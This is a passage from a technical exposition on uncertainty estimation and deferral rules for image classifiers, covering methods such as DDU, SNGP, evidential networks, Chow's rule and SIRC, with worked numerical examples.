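The gradient $\nabla_x$ measures how fast the sum of the kernel values changes as the pixels change, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is two-sided, so it grows as the squared length of the gradient moves above or below 1. A one-sided version, which penalises only values above 1, enforces only smoothness, and it gave much worse uncertainty estimates on the two moons.

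Van Amersfoort and colleagues call their explanation for this "speculative". The gradient at each image gives the direction in which the kernel sum changes fastest, but the network could still be insensitive to changes at right angles to it. The case for the two-sided penalty is therefore experimental, with no proof that it prevents collapse. The penalty also takes a lot of computation, because training has to differentiate the gradient itself.

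Spectral normalization is an alternative that needs less computation. It divides each weight matrix by its spectral norm, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector, so that the layer cannot increase distances. This controls only smoothness; sensitivity comes from residual connections, which add a block's input to its output, turning $x$ into $x + g(x)$. If $g$ multiplies distances by at most $a$, where $a < 1$, the whole block multiplies them by between $1 - a$ and $1 + a$. With $a = 0.5$, the distance between two images shrinks by at most half in each block.

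This guarantee weakens with depth. After ten such blocks, the lower limit is $0.5^{10}$, or about a thousandth of the original distance. Practical settings are often looser. Hofman and colleagues allowed a spectral norm of up to 6 in one of their methods, for which the argument gives no lower limit. *Architecture-agnostic Lipschitz-constant Bayesian header* (2026) normalizes only an added output module, and states that this enforces the module's upper limit but does not preserve distances through the whole network.

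Experiments suggest that spectral normalization and residual connections help some scores. *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles* (2026) reports that, for a network trained on five CIFAR-10 classes, using both raised the AUROC of one disagreement score on SVHN from 0.544 to 0.628. A score that did not use labels still tended to rate SVHN's house-number images as more familiar than images from the training classes.

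*Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) argues that center loss, a training penalty that pulls the features of each class into tighter clusters, hurts OOD detection.

### A change that a classifier may rightly ignore

Sensitivity can conflict with good classification. Van Amersfoort and colleagues give an example with two input variables, $x_1$ and $x_2$, both usually within a few units of zero. The label depends only on the sign of $x_1$, apart from a little random noise, so the best classifier uses only $x_1$.

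Suppose the next input is $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 1000$. It lies about a thousand standard deviations from the training data, so it is certainly OOD, but the classifier will give it the same label as any other input with $x_1 = 1$. If the variables are medical measurements, a doctor should see such an extreme value, but if $x_2$ is the temperature on a distant planet, the classifier should ignore it.

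The training data can't show which case applies, because $x_2$ is unrelated to the label in both. Someone has to decide which changes matter and build that choice into the system. Convolutional networks, for example, apply the same filters across the whole picture, so they are largely insensitive to where a truck appears. Making a network sensitive to other changes forces it to represent details that don't help it classify, which can lower its accuracy.

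### SNGP

The spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP), which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2020, combines spectral normalization with a different last layer. This layer approximates a Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty grows with distance from its training data. It passes the features through a fixed set of random cosine functions, giving a vector $\varphi$, and learns a weight for each one. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, use a version for predicting numbers. With a noise variance of 1, its epistemic uncertainty is

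$$v(x) = \varphi^\top \Big( \lambda I + \sum_i \varphi_i \varphi_i^\top \Big)^{-1} \varphi$$

where the sum runs over the training examples and $\lambda$ sets the uncertainty before training. Take a single cosine function with $\lambda = 1$. If 99 training examples have the value 1, a new example with the value 1 has an uncertainty of $1/(1 + 99)$, or 0.01. With no training examples, it would be 1.

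For classification, the system can run the earlier layers once, draw several sets of class scores from the last layer, and compare them like the outputs of an ensemble. Hofman and colleagues draw 100 sets and compute the mutual information. Mukhoti and colleagues argue that SNGP cannot properly separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty this way because it does not model how the scores of different classes vary together.

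### Mahalanobis distance and DDU

DUQ and SNGP both replace the last layer and change the training. A simpler approach keeps an ordinary classifier and measures distances in its feature space afterwards. The clusters there are usually longer in some directions than in others, and the Mahalanobis distance takes this into account:

$$d_c(x) = \sqrt{(z - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z - \mu_c)}$$

Here $z$ is the feature vector of the image, $\mu_c$ is the average feature vector of class $c$, and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ describes how features spread around their class average. If the standard deviation is 3 in one direction and 1 in another, a displacement of 3 units counts as a distance of 1 in the first direction and 3 in the second.

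In 2018, Lee and colleagues used this distance to detect OOD images, with one covariance matrix for all classes. To get competitive results, they also altered the input images slightly, combined scores from several layers and tuned the method on OOD examples. Mukhoti and colleagues suggest that these additions were needed because nothing had kept the features from collapsing.

Their own method, deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU), omits the additions and controls the features instead:

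1. Train a classifier with residual connections, spectral normalization and an ordinary softmax.
2. Run the training images through it once more. For each class, compute the average feature vector $\mu_c$ and a separate covariance matrix $\Sigma_c$, which together define a Gaussian distribution.
3. For a new image with features $z$, compute the density under all the Gaussians together, where $\pi_c$ is the share of training images in class $c$:

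$$q(z) = \sum_c \pi_c \, \mathcal{N}(z; \mu_c, \Sigma_c)$$

4. Use $-\ln q(z)$ as the epistemic score and the entropy of the softmax probabilities as the aleatoric score.

Low density marks an image as unfamiliar, and its softmax probabilities then mean little. If the density is high, softmax entropy indicates whether the image is clear or ambiguous. Step 2 needs no OOD images or further training, but it needs enough images per class. With 512 features, a class with fewer than 512 images has a covariance matrix with no inverse. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, which is enough.

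A single network's softmax entropy cannot measure both ambiguity and unfamiliarity. In the earlier truck-and-ship example, each of the five networks alone would have an entropy of 0 for the unfamiliar image and 0.693 for the cat-or-dog smudge, so entropy would wrongly rank the smudge as the more unfamiliar of the two. Mukhoti and colleagues prove more generally that if an ensemble's total uncertainty is about the same for two images but its members disagree clearly more on one, at least one member has lower softmax entropy for that image.

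The Gaussians cannot reliably measure both ambiguity and familiarity either. Class probabilities computed from them are often poorly calibrated, because the parameters that best describe where features lie are generally not the ones that best separate the classes. DDU therefore uses the softmax layer to predict labels and measure ambiguity, and uses the Gaussians only to measure familiarity.

### An ambiguous point and a remote point

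The difference is easy to see in a network with two features and two classes. Suppose the cat class is centred at (0, 0) and the dog class at (3, 0), and both have the same number of images, spread around their centres with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. We also assume that the softmax probabilities match these two distributions, and that DUQ uses the same centres with $n = 2$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, which simplifies its kernel to $e^{-d^2}$ for an image at distance $d$ from a centre.

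| Image | Position | Distance to nearest centre | DUQ score | Softmax entropy | DDU score, $-\ln q(z)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical dog | (3, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 2.6 |
| Ambiguous smudge | (1.5, 0) | 1.5 | 0.89 | 0.69 | 3.0 |
| House number | (9, 0) | 6.0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 20.5 |

Softmax entropy is lowest for the house number. Its point lies far on the dog side of the boundary, so the network labels it "dog" with near certainty. A house number at (1.5, 6) would be just as remote but would have an entropy of 0.69, the same as the smudge.

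DUQ assigns high uncertainty to both the smudge and the house number, and its single score does not show why. The kernel falls so quickly with distance that a point halfway between two centroids has a low kernel value for both. If the training data contain many ambiguous images, DUQ can learn to place the two centroids closer together, but van Amersfoort and colleagues had no formal way to separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

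DDU's density score clearly identifies the house number. It barely separates the smudge from the typical dog, which is correct because both are familiar. About a third of dog images lie at least 1.5 from the dog centre. Softmax entropy then separates the smudge from the typical dog. The Mahalanobis distance, which here equals the ordinary distance in the table, also identifies the house number but does not measure ambiguity.

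Mukhoti and colleagues tested this separation on Dirty-MNIST, a set of handwritten digits to which they added digits with several plausible labels. When they trained on more of the set, feature density rose while softmax entropy stayed about the same, as the definitions of the two uncertainties require.

In another experiment, each method selected which digits a person should label next from a pool of 1,000 clear digits and 60,000 ambiguous ones. DDU reached 70% accuracy with 240 labelled digits. Selecting by softmax entropy never got above about 50%, because it favours ambiguous digits, and labelling those improves the network little.

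The architecture also mattered. The feature densities of Dirty-MNIST digits and unfamiliar clothing pictures overlapped in two older kinds of network that lack residual connections. They were well separated in a normalized residual network, as expected from the feature-collapse argument.

These methods have had mixed results in more recent comparisons. Hofman and colleagues found that DDU beat a plain network at OOD detection on CIFAR-10, while DUQ and SNGP did slightly worse than the plain network. On ImageNet, DDU did much worse than the plain network at detecting near-OOD images.

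Wizgall and colleagues reached a more favourable result for SNGP. They generated artificial target values for 13 real data tables so that they could calculate the correct uncertainty, then compared 17 methods with it. SNGP was one of the two that came closest. The task was to predict numbers from tables, so the result may not carry over to images. They also warn that a method can score well on OOD detection without measuring epistemic uncertainty correctly, and that a method that measures it correctly may still detect OOD inputs imperfectly.

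### Networks that output an amount of evidence

Another single-network approach has the network output a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over sets of class probabilities, rather than a single set. The spread of this distribution replaces disagreement in an ensemble as the measure of uncertainty. The distribution has one positive parameter $\alpha_k$ per class. If $S$ is the sum of these parameters, the average probability of class $k$ is $\alpha_k / S$. A larger $S$ concentrates the distribution more tightly around its average.

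In *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*, Malinin and Gales (2018) describe the shapes such a distribution should take. For a clear truck, it should be concentrated near a probability of 1 for "truck". For the cat-or-dog smudge, it should be concentrated around an even split between those two classes. For a house number, it should be spread evenly over all possible sets of probabilities.

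An ordinary classifier almost provides such a distribution already. If $\alpha_k = e^{f_k}$, where $f_k$ is the score for class $k$, the average probabilities are exactly the softmax probabilities. The two earlier sets of scores both gave "truck" a probability of 0.94, but the sum $S$ is about 23,400 for the higher scores (10 and 5) and 0.39 for the lower ones (−1 and −6). The overall level of the scores could therefore indicate familiarity, but standard training doesn't determine this level because it depends only on the softmax probabilities.

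Malinin and Gales set the level with extra training images. Their prior networks learn to output a concentrated distribution for ID images and a flat one, with every $\alpha_k$ equal to 1, for OOD images. The OOD images are either from another dataset or artificial examples near the edge of the training data.

Evidential networks, which Sensoy and colleagues introduced in 2018, need no OOD images. The network outputs an amount of evidence $e_k$ for each class, which is never negative, and with $K$ classes

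$$\alpha_k = e_k + 1, \qquad p_k = \frac{\alpha_k}{S}, \qquad \text{vacuity} = \frac{K}{S}$$

Vacuity is the epistemic score. It is 1 when there is no evidence and falls towards 0 as evidence accumulates.

| Evidence, with ten classes | $S$ | Largest probability | Vacuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 for truck | 100 | 0.91 | 0.10 |
| 45 for cat and 45 for dog | 100 | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| None | 10 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

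Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning*, interpret evidence as a pseudo-count. A Bayesian who starts with a flat Dirichlet distribution and observes 90 "truck" labels ends up with the distribution in the first row. The evidential network outputs 90 because its training rewarded evidence for the correct class and penalised evidence for the others, not because it observed 90 labels for the image.

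Posterior networks tie the evidence for each class more closely to the training data. Hofman and colleagues give the formula as $\alpha_k = 1 + N_k\, p(z \mid k)$, where $N_k$ is the number of training images in class $k$ and $p(z \mid k)$ is the density of that class at the image's features $z$. With 5,000 training images of trucks and a density of 0.02, the evidence for "truck" is 100. Far from every class, the density is close to zero, so the distribution becomes flat.

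This count is not literal either, because density depends on the scale of the features. Hofman and colleagues used a six-dimensional feature space for CIFAR-10, and doubling every feature in that space would divide the density by 64 without changing any image. Posterior networks also share DDU's weakness. If the features of a house number fall among those of trucks, it receives as much evidence as a truck.

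### Does the training loss identify epistemic uncertainty?

Each training image has a label, but the data don't include how uncertain the network should be about it. Critics argue that a network therefore cannot learn its epistemic uncertainty from the usual losses. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) analyses the problem for a wide range of losses. *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (2024) summarises its theorems and extends the analysis.

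Some losses depend only on the average class probabilities. Multiplying all the $\alpha_k$ by ten leaves these averages unchanged, so the loss is the same for very different amounts of evidence, and no single set of $\alpha_k$ minimizes it.

Other losses take the average error over all the sets of probabilities that the Dirichlet distribution describes. These losses do have a best answer, but it is a distribution with no spread. Suppose that 70% of the labels for one kind of smudge are "cat" and 30% are "dog". With parameters of 7 and 3, the average logarithmic loss is 0.664. With 70 and 30 it is 0.616, and as the parameters grow without limit in the same ratio it approaches 0.611. A Bayesian who had seen only ten labels would stay near 7 and 3, but larger parameters in that ratio always give a lower loss, however few labels there are.

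Evidential training therefore adds a penalty for departing from a flat distribution. The penalty keeps the evidence finite, but its weight determines how much evidence minimizes the loss. In the loss that Liu and colleagues derive, the ideal total evidence for a training image is 1 divided by that weight. With a weight of 0.01 and ten classes, the total is 100 and the vacuity is 10/110, or 0.09, whether the training set contains a hundred images of trucks or a hundred thousand. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) calls this a basic flaw of many such losses, because epistemic uncertainty should shrink as the training data grow.

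In one defense of evidential networks, Liu and colleagues accept that the uncertainty does not vanish with unlimited data. They reinterpret it as distributional uncertainty, which concerns the class probabilities for one image, and treat uncertainty about the network's weights as separate and outside what evidential networks cover. This makes the theory more consistent, but they can no longer claim that vacuity measures what the model would learn from more data.

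*Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) argues that the flat starting distribution and the penalty are meant to produce high uncertainty away from the training data. But the penalty acts only on training images, so its effect on an image of a house number depends on how the network generalises. *Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) reports that evidential training can produce very large evidence even for random noise, and proposes a different loss and a last layer that limits the evidence.

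The most modest defence of evidential learning is that it is a useful heuristic. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which applies the method to users' clicks, takes this position and accepts the theoretical criticism. It stops training early and adds a term that rewards spread, so that the distribution does not shrink to a point.

A heuristic could be enough for rejecting images, because a threshold only requires ranking them well by uncertainty. Jürgens and colleagues describe these measures of epistemic uncertainty as relative rather than absolute. But the rankings have not been good in recent tests. Hofman and colleagues found evidential and posterior networks among the worst methods for OOD detection on ImageNet. Both also did worse than a plain network on CIFAR-10, though by a smaller margin.

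## Deciding which images to defer

An uncertainty score ranks images, but a system also needs a rule for deciding from the score which ones to defer to people. The best rule depends on how much harm a wrong label does, how much work a review takes and how many unfamiliar images arrive.

### Chow's rule

Suppose each wrong label costs 1 and each review costs $\varepsilon$. If the classifier gives an image $x$ its most probable label, the expected cost is the probability that this label is wrong. A review costs $\varepsilon$ whatever the image shows. The total cost is lowest when the system takes the cheaper option for each image, so it should reject $x$ when

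$$1 - \max_k p(k \mid x) > \varepsilon$$

This is Chow's rule. If a review counts as a loss of 0.2, as in the earlier example of 1,000 images, the classifier needs a top probability of at least 0.8 to label an image itself. *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction* (Franc and Paplham, 2025) gives the rule for any loss function, which is to reject an image when the expected loss of the best label exceeds the loss from rejecting. This version also works when some mistakes are worse than others, such as when calling a truck a bird is worse than calling it an automobile.

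*Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Open-Set Recognition* (2026) points out that the probability of error is the best score when all mistakes are equally bad. Entropy can rank images differently. Suppose one image has probabilities of 0.60 for truck and 0.40 for ship, and another has 0.65 for truck with the other 0.35 spread evenly over nine classes. The entropy is 0.67 for the first image and 1.42 for the second, so an entropy threshold would reject the second one first, even though its label is more likely to be right. If a review counts as 0.38 of a mistake, Chow's rule rejects images whose probability of error is above 0.38, which here is only the first image.

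Some operators don't know their costs and prefer to fix either the share of images that the classifier labels or the error rate on those images. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier researchers proved both versions still lead to a threshold on expected loss, with only its position changed.

A real system can only estimate the class probabilities, for example with the averaged probabilities $\bar p_k$ of an ensemble. The expected loss, $1 - \max_k \bar p_k$, then includes both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

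### Rejecting by regret

Franc and Paplham propose a different rule, the epistemic reject option. It rejects an image when the expected regret exceeds a rejection cost $\delta$. Regret is the model's expected loss minus that of the best possible predictor on the same image. Nobody has the best possible predictor, so the calculation averages over the weight settings that fit the training data. For an ensemble of $M$ networks and a cost of 1 per wrong label, it gives

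$$E(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \max_k p_{m,k} \; - \; \max_k \bar p_k$$

The first term is the expected accuracy if we knew which network had the right probabilities, and the second is the expected accuracy of the ensemble's own label.

The table applies both rules to four sets of predictions, with a rejection cost of 0.2 in each case.

| Predictions of the five networks | Expected loss | Expected regret | Chow's rule | Regret rule |
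|---|---|---|---|---|
| All give cat 0.5 and dog 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | Defer | Label |
| Three give truck 1, two give ship 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | Defer | Defer |
| Three give truck 1, two give truck 0.6 and ship 0.4 | 0.16 | 0 | Label | Label |
| All give truck 0.99 and automobile 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | Label | Label |

The rules differ on the first image, which half of all careful annotators would call a cat and half a dog. Every predictor is wrong about it half the time, so the expected loss is 0.5, well above the cost of a review, and a rule based on expected loss defers the image. A rule based on regret does not, because the regret is 0: no amount of training data would improve the prediction.

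The right rule depends on what the reviewer can do. Adding the best possible predictor's expected loss to both sides of the regret rule gives a comparison between the model's expected loss and $\delta$ plus the best predictor's expected loss. The first is the expected loss from labelling the image, and the second is the expected loss from rejecting it. The regret rule therefore suits cases where review adds a loss of $\delta$ and the reviewer makes the same unavoidable mistakes as the best predictor. Chow's rule suits a reviewer who can find the correct label at a fixed loss, perhaps by looking at the original photograph instead of the 32-pixel copy.

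In the third case, the networks give different probabilities, and their mutual information is 0.17. But all five give "truck" the highest probability, so learning which network is right would not change the label, and the regret is 0. Franc and Paplham show that mutual information is the expected regret under a different loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true class. Thresholding mutual information is therefore the best regret rule for a system that reports probabilities, but only an approximation for one that reports labels.

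Franc and Paplham tested their rule on artificial data, where they could calculate every quantity exactly. In 3,000 trials, the task was to predict numbers from noisy cubic curves. The epistemic rule gave the lowest regret on accepted inputs at every training-set size. With few examples, a rule based on total uncertainty did almost as well, because most of the uncertainty was epistemic. It fell behind as the training set grew and noise became the main source of uncertainty. Franc and Paplham left tests on real data to later work.

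Paplhám and colleagues showed that the two rules are the ends of a single family. If a system must limit both expected loss and regret on the images it accepts, the best score is

$$(1 - \lambda)\,A(x) + \lambda\, E(x), \qquad \tfrac{1}{2} \le \lambda \le 1$$

where $A$ is the best predictor's expected loss and $E$ is the regret. With $\lambda = 1/2$, the score ranks images by total expected loss, as in Chow's rule. With $\lambda = 1$, it uses regret alone.

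They then measured how much the choice between expected loss and regret matters on CIFAR-10H, which provides about fifty human labels for each CIFAR-10 test image. Taking the annotators' votes as the true probabilities, they found that for an ordinary classifier the two ranked the images almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.99, so the two ideal rules would defer nearly the same images. The rankings can differ more when a model comes closer to the true probabilities, because most of its remaining loss is then unavoidable. On a group of other image collections, training on the annotators' full votes instead of one label per image lowered the median correlation from 0.95 to 0.76.

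Both rules assume that one of the ten labels is right. For an image of a house number, all ten are wrong, so even the best predictor limited to those labels would be wrong and the true regret would be 0. The predictions of an ensemble's members may still differ enough to cause a rejection.

### A rule for mistakes and unfamiliar images

Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, add that possibility. Their system pays for three things: wrong labels on ID images, rejected ID images and accepted OOD images. Let $P_{\text{in}}(x)$ and $P_{\text{out}}(x)$ be the densities of ID and OOD images at $x$, and let $g(x) = P_{\text{out}}(x)/P_{\text{in}}(x)$ be their ratio. The best rule is to reject $x$ when

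$$(1 - c_{\text{in}} - c_{\text{out}})\Big(1 - \max_k P_{\text{in}}(k \mid x)\Big) + c_{\text{out}}\, g(x) > c_{\text{in}}$$

$c_{\text{in}}$ is the penalty for rejecting an ID image, $c_{\text{out}}$ is the penalty for accepting an OOD image, and $1 - c_{\text{in}} - c_{\text{out}}$ is the penalty for mislabelling an ID image. The left side adds the expected penalty for a class error to the expected penalty for labelling an unfamiliar image. If an image could never come from the ID source, the system always rejects it.

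When $c_{\text{out}} = 0$, the rejection rule no longer depends on the density ratio and reduces to Chow's rule. When $c_{\text{in}} + c_{\text{out}} = 1$, classification errors carry no penalty, and the system rejects images based only on the density ratio, as in OOD detection.

In the general case, accepting an image requires more confidence as $g(x)$ rises. Once $g(x)$ exceeds $c_{\text{in}}/c_{\text{out}}$, the image is deferred even if the classifier is completely confident in a class. A fixed threshold on softmax confidence cannot make this adjustment, because softmax divides the probability among only the ten known classes.

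Suppose one image has a 1% chance of lying outside the ten classes and another has a 90% chance. For both, "truck" has 94% of the remaining probability, so softmax confidence is 0.94. But "truck" has a 93% chance of being correct for the first image and a 9% chance for the second. Narasimhan and colleagues proved that, for any fixed softmax threshold, there is a classification problem in which that threshold makes the wrong decisions. The largest class score before softmax can fail too, because it also contains no information about the OOD source.

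### An example with three costs

The rule is easier to apply with probabilities than with densities. Let $q$ be the probability that an image is OOD, and let $p$ be the probability of the top class if the image is ID. Suppose a review costs 1, a wrong label on an ID image costs 20 and an accepted OOD image costs 50. These costs are purely illustrative. Accepting the image has an expected cost of

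$$20(1 - q)(1 - p) + 50q$$

and the system should defer the image when this is more than 1.

| Top class probability $p$ | OOD probability $q$ | Cost from class error | Cost from OOD | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.001 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.65 | Accept |
| 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 2.50 | 2.69 | Defer |
| 0.90 | 0.001 | 2.00 | 0.05 | 2.05 | Defer |

Accepting the image with the highest class probability carries the highest expected loss. No fixed threshold on $p$ could produce these three decisions, because any threshold that accepts 0.97 also accepts 0.99. A threshold on $q$ alone would also fail, because the first and third images have the same $q$.

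At these costs, an image that is certainly ID needs a top class probability of at least 0.95 to avoid review. An image with an OOD probability above 2% needs review even if $p$ is 1.

Rearranging the comparison gives the same form as the rule of Narasimhan and colleagues. The system should defer when

$$20(1 - p) + 49\,\frac{q}{1 - q} > 1$$

The factor is 49 instead of 50 because reviewing an OOD image also costs 1. The odds $q/(1-q)$ equal the density ratio $g(x)$ multiplied by the odds that any incoming image is OOD, so the share of OOD images in the stream affects each decision. If 1% of all images are OOD, the second image in the table has a density ratio of about 5.2. If only 0.1% were OOD, the same density ratio would give $q = 0.005$ and an acceptance cost of 0.46, so the system should accept the image.

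The example also assumes that every review has the same cost, but a reviewer may recognise a house number in a second and spend a minute on a smudge. The cost also rises when a queue builds up, because urgent images have to wait behind the others. To account for these differences, the comparison would need a separate review cost for each image or hour of the day, and it would also need an allowance for reviewers' mistakes.

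*Know When to Abstain* (2025) scores an image by comparing how likely it is among correct predictions with how likely it is among wrong ones, grouping class errors and OOD images together. This is simpler than using a separate term for each, but with a single category for wrong predictions, the score cannot reflect a penalty of 20 for one kind of mistake and 50 for another.

### Thresholds from familiar images

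Most of the scores described so far, such as mutual information or the distance to a cluster, are not probabilities, so operators cannot insert them into a cost formula. A common solution is to choose the threshold from the scores of ID images kept out of training. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz (2023), in *Unified uncertainty calibration*, describe the usual procedure, which they call reject-or-classify:

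1. Compute the epistemic score $u(x)$ for each held-out ID image.
2. Set the threshold at the 95th percentile of these scores.
3. Reject new images at or above the threshold and label the rest with the most probable class.

This method requires neither OOD images nor cost estimates. It sends about 5% of ID images to review, whether the classifier mislabels 1% or 20% of all ID images. It does not control the share of OOD images that the classifier accepts.

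The percentile is an estimate, so the true rejection rate for ID images may differ from 5%. The difference would typically be about 0.7 percentage points with 1,000 held-out images and about 2.2 points with 100. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) recommends a large held-out set and a safety margin from a statistical bound. One such bound, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, limits the difference to 4.3 points for 1,000 images and 1.4 points for 10,000, with 95% confidence.

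These figures hold only while new ID images resemble the held-out ones. If a camera lens gets dirty, ordinary trucks receive higher scores, and many more than 5% of them go to review. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) therefore sets the threshold from the scores of recent, unlabelled images. The method must allow for some of these images being OOD. Suppose operators want to reject at most 5% of ID images and know that no more than 10% of the stream is OOD. The method would reject the highest-scoring 4.5% of the stream, less an allowance for the limited sample. Even if every rejected image were ID, this would be at most 5% of the ID images.

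In a stream of 1,000 images with 100 house numbers, this cautious threshold would reject at most 45 images, so the system would accept at least 55 house numbers. A threshold that rejects more images requires an assumption about why the scores have risen. The same work proves that unlabelled images alone are not enough to tell whether the ID images have changed or OOD images have arrived.

### A review budget

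A percentile threshold does not limit how many images people must review. In a stream of 900 CIFAR-10 photographs and 100 house numbers, it sends about 45 photographs to review and perhaps all of the house numbers. If 500 of the 1,000 images were house numbers, it could send as many as 525 to review.

Narasimhan and colleagues instead let the operator set the largest share of images the system may reject and the cost of accepting an OOD image relative to that of a wrong ID label. The system then defers the images with the highest cost of acceptance, up to that limit. If people could review only one of the three images in the cost table, the system would defer the one with a cost of 2.69. If they could review two, it would also defer the one with a cost of 2.05.

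The limit on reviews in effect adds a penalty for each review, and the penalty rises as reviewers become scarcer. But when the number of reviews is fixed, a sudden increase in unfamiliar images can leave some of them unreviewed. With 50 reviews for 100 images of house numbers, the classifier will label at least 50 of them, however good the score is.

Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, set a minimum share $t$ of ID images that the system must accept. With a weight $\alpha$ on the share of OOD images accepted and $1 - \alpha$ on the average loss on accepted ID images, the best score is

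$$s(x) = r(x) + \frac{\alpha\, t}{1 - \alpha}\, g(x)$$

where $r(x)$ is the expected loss from a class error. For $\alpha = 0.5$ and $t = 0.95$, it is $r(x) + 0.95\,g(x)$. The weight on $g(x)$ does not depend on how common OOD images are, which is useful because operators rarely know that share and it can change from day to day. The number of reviews, however, still rises when more OOD images arrive.

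### Combining two scores with SIRC

The best rule needs good estimates of both class errors and unfamiliarity, but an OOD detector alone may estimate only unfamiliarity. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, found that some detectors separate ID from OOD images better than softmax does because they give wrongly classified ID images more favourable scores. The system then accepts more of these mistakes.

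One test used a 200-class version of ImageNet and a network with a 19% error rate. Softmax confidence ranked a correctly classified image above a wrongly classified one 90.4% of the time. The energy score, which is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated class scores, did so 82.1% of the time. Two scores computed only from the features did no better than chance.

Xia and Bouganis note that a system that rejects both OOD images and images it is likely to misclassify does not need to tell them apart. Separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty is therefore less useful in such a system, unless one kind of mistake does more harm than the other or the two kinds of image need different reviewers.

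Xia and Bouganis designed softmax information retaining combination (SIRC) to keep the strengths of softmax while adding information from the features. It combines a primary score $S_1$, such as softmax confidence, with a secondary score $S_2$ that tends to be lower for OOD images:

$$C = -(S_1^{\max} - S_1)\left(1 + e^{-b(S_2 - a)}\right)$$

The system rejects images with a low $C$. The secondary score $S_2$ can be, for example, the sum of the absolute feature values. The parameters are $a = \mu - 3\sigma$ and $b = 1/\sigma$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of $S_2$ on ID images. One can then use labelled, held-out ID images to choose the threshold, for example one that accepts 95% of the correctly classified images.

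The table shows the resulting uncertainty, $-C$, when $S_1$ is softmax confidence.

| Softmax confidence | Secondary score | SIRC uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | At the ID average | 0.03 |
| 0.90 | At the ID average | 0.10 |
| 0.97 | 6 standard deviations below | 0.63 |
| 0.99 | 6 standard deviations below | 0.21 |
| 0.999 | 6 standard deviations below | 0.02 |

For images with ordinary features, the second factor is close to 1, so SIRC ranks them almost exactly as softmax does. When the features are unusual, the factor grows quickly, and SIRC can reject an image even if the prediction is confident. In the ImageNet experiment, adding a secondary score to softmax confidence raised the average AUROC for OOD images against correctly classified ID images from 91.0% to 92.6%. SIRC also does little harm when the secondary score is uninformative. On colonoscopy images, where the same secondary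 score did worse than chance, the combined score stayed close to softmax.

The last row of the table shows a weakness of multiplying the two factors. Very high softmax confidence makes the uncertainty low even when the features are highly unusual. A house number with a confidence of 0.999 and highly unusual features gets a lower uncertainty than an ordinary photograph with a confidence of 0.97. The best rule avoids this by adding its two terms.

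Narasimhan and colleagues tested an additive version of the rule that uses existing scores in place of the true probabilities and density ratio. They used CIFAR-100 as the ID set and SVHN as the OOD set. They averaged the penalty for accepted images over all rejection rates, weighting an accepted OOD image three times as heavily as a wrong label on an ID image. In one set of runs, the average penalty was 0.318 for softmax confidence, 0.270 for SIRC and 0.204 for the additive rule with the same secondary score as SIRC.

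But the additive rule depends heavily on its estimate of the density ratio. With that secondary score, it scored 0.461 on pictures of textures, against 0.350 for softmax, where lower is better. On ImageNet, another secondary score made it worse than softmax on all eight OOD sets. SIRC's more conservative formula may therefore be safer when the secondary score is unreliable.

Some of SIRC's disadvantage also comes from its default parameters. Franc and colleagues gave SIRC and the additive rule the same good estimate of the density ratio and tested them on ImageNet with a set of closely related OOD classes. On a similar averaged loss, SIRC scored 13.2% with its defaults and the additive rule scored 6.1%. When they chose the parameters using the test images, which no real system could do, SIRC scored 6.6% and the additive rule 5.9%.

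### Unified uncertainty calibration

Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz criticise reject-or-classify for three reasons. Its decision to reject doesn't depend on how clear the class is, so it may defer an unusual but obvious truck. It rejects or accepts with complete certainty, even when the score is close to the threshold. The epistemic score may also be on a different scale from the class scores, so it may grow too slowly to outweigh them on OOD images.

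Their alternative, unified uncertainty calibration, turns rejection into an extra class. For CIFAR-10, the procedure would be as follows:

1. Find the 95th percentile of $u(x)$ on held-out ID images.
2. Give the 5% of images above it a new label, "reject", and leave the other labels unchanged.
3. Fit a curve $\tau_u$ that converts $u(x)$ into an eleventh class score, so that softmax over all eleven scores predicts the new labels as well as possible.
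4. For a new image, compute the eleven probabilities and reject the image if "reject" is the most probable class.

Suppose "truck" scores 10, the other nine classes score 5, and the curve gives "reject" a score of 6. "Truck" then has a probability of 0.93 and "reject" 0.02. If the epistemic score rises enough to lift "reject" to 12, its probability becomes 0.87. Adding the "reject" score also makes the overall level of the class scores matter, whereas ordinary softmax depends only on the differences between them. If every class score falls by 11, to −1 for "truck" and −6 for the others, a "reject" score of 6 gets more than 99% of the probability.

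This method can accept an image with high epistemic uncertainty if one class score is even higher. That helps it accept the unusual truck, but it can also accept a house number with a very high "truck" score. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz found that the method does better than the simple threshold on OOD images when more of them fall in the region that only the method rejects than in the region that only the threshold rejects.

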